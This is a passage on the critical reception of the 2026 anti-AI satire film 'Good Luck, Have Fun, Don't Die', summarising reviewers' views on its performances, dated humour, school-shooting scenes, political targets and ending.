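Most critics liked the film, though their average ratings were moderate. On Rotten Tomatoes, 81% of 232 critics' reviews are positive, but that percentage counts a lukewarm recommendation the same as a rave. The average rating there is 7.1 out of 10. Metacritic, which gives some publications more weight, has a similar average of 66 out of 100 from 32 reviews.

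Some of the reviews behind the film's 81% on Rotten Tomatoes were mixed, and the site usually counts three stars out of five as positive. Craig Mathieson of The Age gave the film three stars and called it "kind of a mess", but with propulsive energy. Helen O'Hara of Empire also gave it three, saying it started well but then ran short of room for its ideas.

CinemaScore, which polls cinema audiences on opening night, reported an average grade of B on a scale from A+ to F. That is a weaker result than it sounds, since people who see a film on its first night mostly expect to enjoy it. The audience score on Rotten Tomatoes is 85%, based on more than 1,000 verified ticket buyers.

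### Rockwell and the people around him

Sam Rockwell got the warmest reviews. Coyle, reviewing for the Associated Press, thought he lifted the film nearly as much as Johnny Depp had lifted *Pirates of the Caribbean*. Delgadillo, in *'Good Luck Have Fun Don't Die' Feels Cruelly Outdated*, disliked most of the film but called Rockwell the best thing in it by far. Esther Rosenfield of Little White Lies, who disliked almost everything about the film, thought he looked bored. She gave it 4 for anticipation, 2 for enjoyment and 1 in retrospect, and wrote that Verbinski should return to director's jail.

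Critics were less impressed by the other characters. Grierson (2026), in Screen Daily, wanted more of a human element, and The Pitch's *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die has human flaws* singled out Mark and Janet as the barest of sketches. Critics also disagreed about the flashbacks that introduce the characters. Delgadillo said they kill the tension whenever the mission gets going. Volk (2026), in *Roguelike-like Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, found them mostly successful, though he could imagine enjoying a 90-minute film set entirely in the diner.

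The Movie Waffler's *New Release Review* (2026) faulted the film because the main recruits have already lived through a technological nightmare, yet none of them mentions it to the man who says that machines are about to take over.

### Shouting the message

Few critics found the film subtle. Justin Clark of Slant Magazine wrote that the opening speech threatens to "go full Boomer" and that the flashbacks make *Black Mirror*, the British series of dark stories about technology, feel obtuse. But he defended the approach, arguing that the film's horrors are close to what people already tolerate for convenience, and that they are more unnerving because the film is so obvious about them.

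Other admirers liked the film's blunt political stance against AI. Rachel Leishman of The Mary Sue gave it full marks, largely because it never suggests that AI is fine. Screen Anarchy called it perhaps the most direct attack on AI so far, and forgave it for being didactic at times.

Rosenfield called the satire "painfully obvious". Stephen A. Russell of Time Out thought the screenplay explained everything for viewers distracted by their phones, and suggested that an AI might have written it. The Reader (2026) summed up the thesis as "sometimes computers are bad". Its critic also found the opening speech clunky but thought the film grew cleverer as it went on, while most of the other critics thought the opposite.

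Kevin Maher of The Times gave the film two stars. He agreed wholeheartedly that social media is evil and that we are all going to die, but the film still bored him. His review is a useful check on Leishman's five-star review because he shares the beliefs she praises.

Robinson told Script Magazine that the Man From the Future gave him licence to be unsubtle, since the character is short of time, exhausted and annoyed with everyone. That answers the complaint for the speech in the diner, where a tactful prophet would be less funny and less believable, but not for the flashbacks, because the Man isn't in them. His mood can't explain the joke in which Mark tries to teach *Anna Karenina* and his pupils ask whether it is young adult fiction. Robinson also said that writing in "primary colors and absolutes" is fun and relaxing, which may better explain the film's lack of subtlety.

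Another reason for the film's choppy form was that Robinson liked the idea of telling short bursts of story in a film about shrinking attention spans. Rosenfield hated the effect and compared the film's barrage of images to scrolling through TikTok.

### Old jokes about phones

Several critics found the film dated. Sight and Sound, the British Film Institute's magazine, said its jokes about badly timed selfies were long out of date and compared some of the random humour to Nyan Cat, an internet cartoon of a flying cat. Rosenfield said the satire of phones and social media would have felt dated years ago, and that seeing it in 2026 was "like watching a period piece". Delgadillo was tired of seeing teenagers portrayed as phone zombies and said Ingrid is the only young character with any depth.

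Engadget's *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die rails against AI in style* noted that Verbinski is 61 and Robinson 47, and found some "old man yells at cloud" energy in the film, but thought it suited the satire. Sight and Sound's critic found some charm in the mix of stale gags and sharp observation, and thought the film's anger was just enough to make it work.

Coyle called the film "ridiculously plausible" and "obsessed with the right things", but thought it too long and less imaginative than *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. Grierson agreed that the film identifies a real social problem, but objected that it uses its characters mainly to mock people for having it. Clark thought the attack at the school was as scary as anything in the zombie film *28 Years Later*, and possibly scarier because the teenagers show no trace of who they used to be.

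The script's age explains much of this, since most of the first half dates from 2017. The selfie jokes have aged, but people still use social media feeds, so critics are more convincing when they fault the humour than when they fault its target. Sight and Sound took the clips on the diners' phones to be AI-generated, which would make the opening images more up to date than the speech that interrupts them.

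Rosenfield's more serious criticism was that the film's AI has little specific resemblance to the technology people deal with now. That is a fair criticism of the boy on his heap of cables, but less so of Susan's deadbot, which her review doesn't mention and which is much closer to a present-day chatbot.

### The school shooting

Studios had wanted the school shooting cut, but many critics liked that part best. Coyle called the cheaper clones, which come with advertisements, the film's "darkest and best joke". Volk thought Susan's story was the best of the flashbacks. Even Rosenfield called the cloning business "cutting and original", and Delgadillo said the story was powerful because it shows how ordinary such killings have become in the United States.

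The Pitch found some of the film's most interesting ideas in Susan's story, but thought it presented them as jokes "increasingly in poor taste" and clashed with the sillier adventure around it. Walter Chaw of Film Freak Central admired the attempt to combine an ironic warning with a painful family drama, but didn't think it worked.

Robinson seems to know how far the jokes go. He told Script Magazine that one line, "It's a shame when they're great and they get shot by their peers", still shocks him whenever he watches the film.

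Verbinski defended the film's scenes about shootings in his interview with Filmmaker. He said that anyone who attacks them is stepping into a spotlight the film has provided, because they would rather talk about how people discuss the shootings than about the shootings themselves. In his view, they end up criticising the people who point out that society has normalised the violence.

He has a point about viewers who find the subject off limits. The satire targets the mothers' calm, and a more respectful version would lose that. But he also treats every objection as proof that the film is right. A scene with a good reason to exist can still clash in tone with a giant cat, and his defence doesn't address the critic at The Pitch, who took the subject seriously and complained about the tone.

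Lamplight Review, which praised the film highly, reported that a dozen people left a Berlin festival screening within the first hour. They may have objected to the shootings or just found the film loud and long.

### Who gets the blame

The critic in Splice Today's *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die is a Shallow Critique* (2026) enjoyed much of the film but was the angriest of the reviewers on this point. The critic found Susan's story effective but wrote that it "blames no one". Children keep dying, and the film doesn't address gun culture or the politics that protects it. The critic found the same gap in the film's treatment of technology. Ingrid's nose bleeds near any phone, however it is being used, so the trouble seems to be technology in general rather than disinformation or harassment.

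Splice Today's critic listed benefits of phones and the internet that the film leaves out. People have used phones to record police brutality, and queer teenagers have found friends online. The Man complains that the bookshops and record shops have gone, but people can get more books and music than ever. The critic also thought it was easier to scold teenagers and their mothers than to go after the billionaires who own the platforms.

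Erikson made a similar complaint in *Film Review*. He thought the film treats phone addiction as a kind of magic, cut off from the desperation and economic inequality behind other addictions. The companies that profit from it escape "largely untouched", with only traces of them in the film, such as the bar codes on the clones' necks. David Walsh of the World Socialist Web Site gave the film zero stars out of four for nearly the opposite reason. He objected to its hostility to technology, saying that technology can serve oppression but that humanity also needs it to free itself.

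Clark saw the end of humanity as the by-product of a single nameless corporation that makes the phones, social media, AI apps and headsets. Engadget traced all the characters' problems to capitalism and the unchecked spread of technology.

The cloning scheme partly supports the complaint that the satire blames no one. That complaint is too strong, because when a salesman offers Susan a large discount if her cloned son delivers one advertisement a day, the joke is clearly aimed at businesses that charge people to avoid advertising. But the government also supports the scheme, which spreads the blame further, and critics differed on who was running it. Sight and Sound described an AI company preying on bereaved parents, while The Spool described a secret government programme. If attentive viewers can't agree on who is responsible, the satire is probably less pointed than it could be.

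Splice Today's critic asked whether a nine-year-old or the oligarchs really have power over people's lives. Susan recognises the nine-year-old as a clone, most likely made by the same business that sold her a son who came with advertisements. That would connect the company to the AI and answer much of the complaint. But the recruits never try to find out who ordered the boy, and the Man's next plan doesn't involve any company. The film doesn't answer the criticism about guns, since it shows one shooting after another and never addresses how the killers got their weapons.

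Splice Today allowed that the film might be criticising itself, since near the end it compares the excitement and happy endings people get from films with what they get from AI and social media. The reviewer didn't accept this as an excuse. Delgadillo noticed a related irony in a story about corporate brainwashing that keeps mentioning Uber, Pepsi and Disney princesses.

### Hope or surrender

Sight and Sound said that the film, despite its pessimistic turns, presents the dominance of generative AI as "far from a foregone conclusion". This is compatible with a script in which superintelligence arrives in every timeline, because an AI can exist without ruling anyone, and the Man is trying to prevent it from ruling. The review also concerned the generative AI already in use, which is software that produces text, pictures and video. It began with companies telling artists that the spread of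 such software is inevitable, but artists can refuse to use it whether or not anyone defeats a superintelligence.

Chaw found it curious that the Man wants to control the AI from its creation instead of killing the boy who builds it. He saw accepting the AI's arrival as surrender and called the plan "a quisling's solution", after the Norwegian politician who collaborated with the Nazis. He compared it to the way Democratic leaders in the United States have responded to fascism. Lamplight Review enjoyed the Man's choice, especially the moment when he dismisses murdering a child as both barbaric and stupid.

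Lamplight Review is right by the rules of the story. Chaw is really objecting to the rule that superintelligence always arrives, which Robinson invented and could have written differently.

Clark and Screen Daily both called the film nihilistic, which is hard to reconcile with a hero who has failed 117 times and goes straight back with a better idea. "There's still more work to be done," Verbinski told Bui. The hopeful reading has an ugly side, though. The Man plans to make everyone on Earth ill without asking them, because he doesn't trust them to reject the AI on their own.

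Critics were just as divided on whether the ending works as drama. The Reader praised a "genuinely well-delivered finale", and Screen Anarchy found the climax surprising and somehow inevitable. But Movies We Texted About's *'Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die' is a Gonzo Thrill Ride* (2026) said the film "botches the ending" after nearly pulling everything off. Rosenfield saw total narrative collapse. Coyle thought the set-up was better than the follow-through, but added that this is true of most science fiction films.

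### People who work on AI

No AI researcher or safety organisation appears to have published a substantial response to the film. Its short, poorly attended run in cinemas may be part of the reason. The reviews don't make up for this, because most are about phones, social media and generative AI. Leishman, for example, complained about people asking Grok, X's built-in chatbot, to explain posts they could have worked out for themselves, and ended her argument for the film with "Hire humans!"

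The technology site Engadget recommended the film to readers who are sick of AI products and think the idea of "true AI" is a farce. Robinson probably doesn't share that view, since he found Bostrom's book terrifying.
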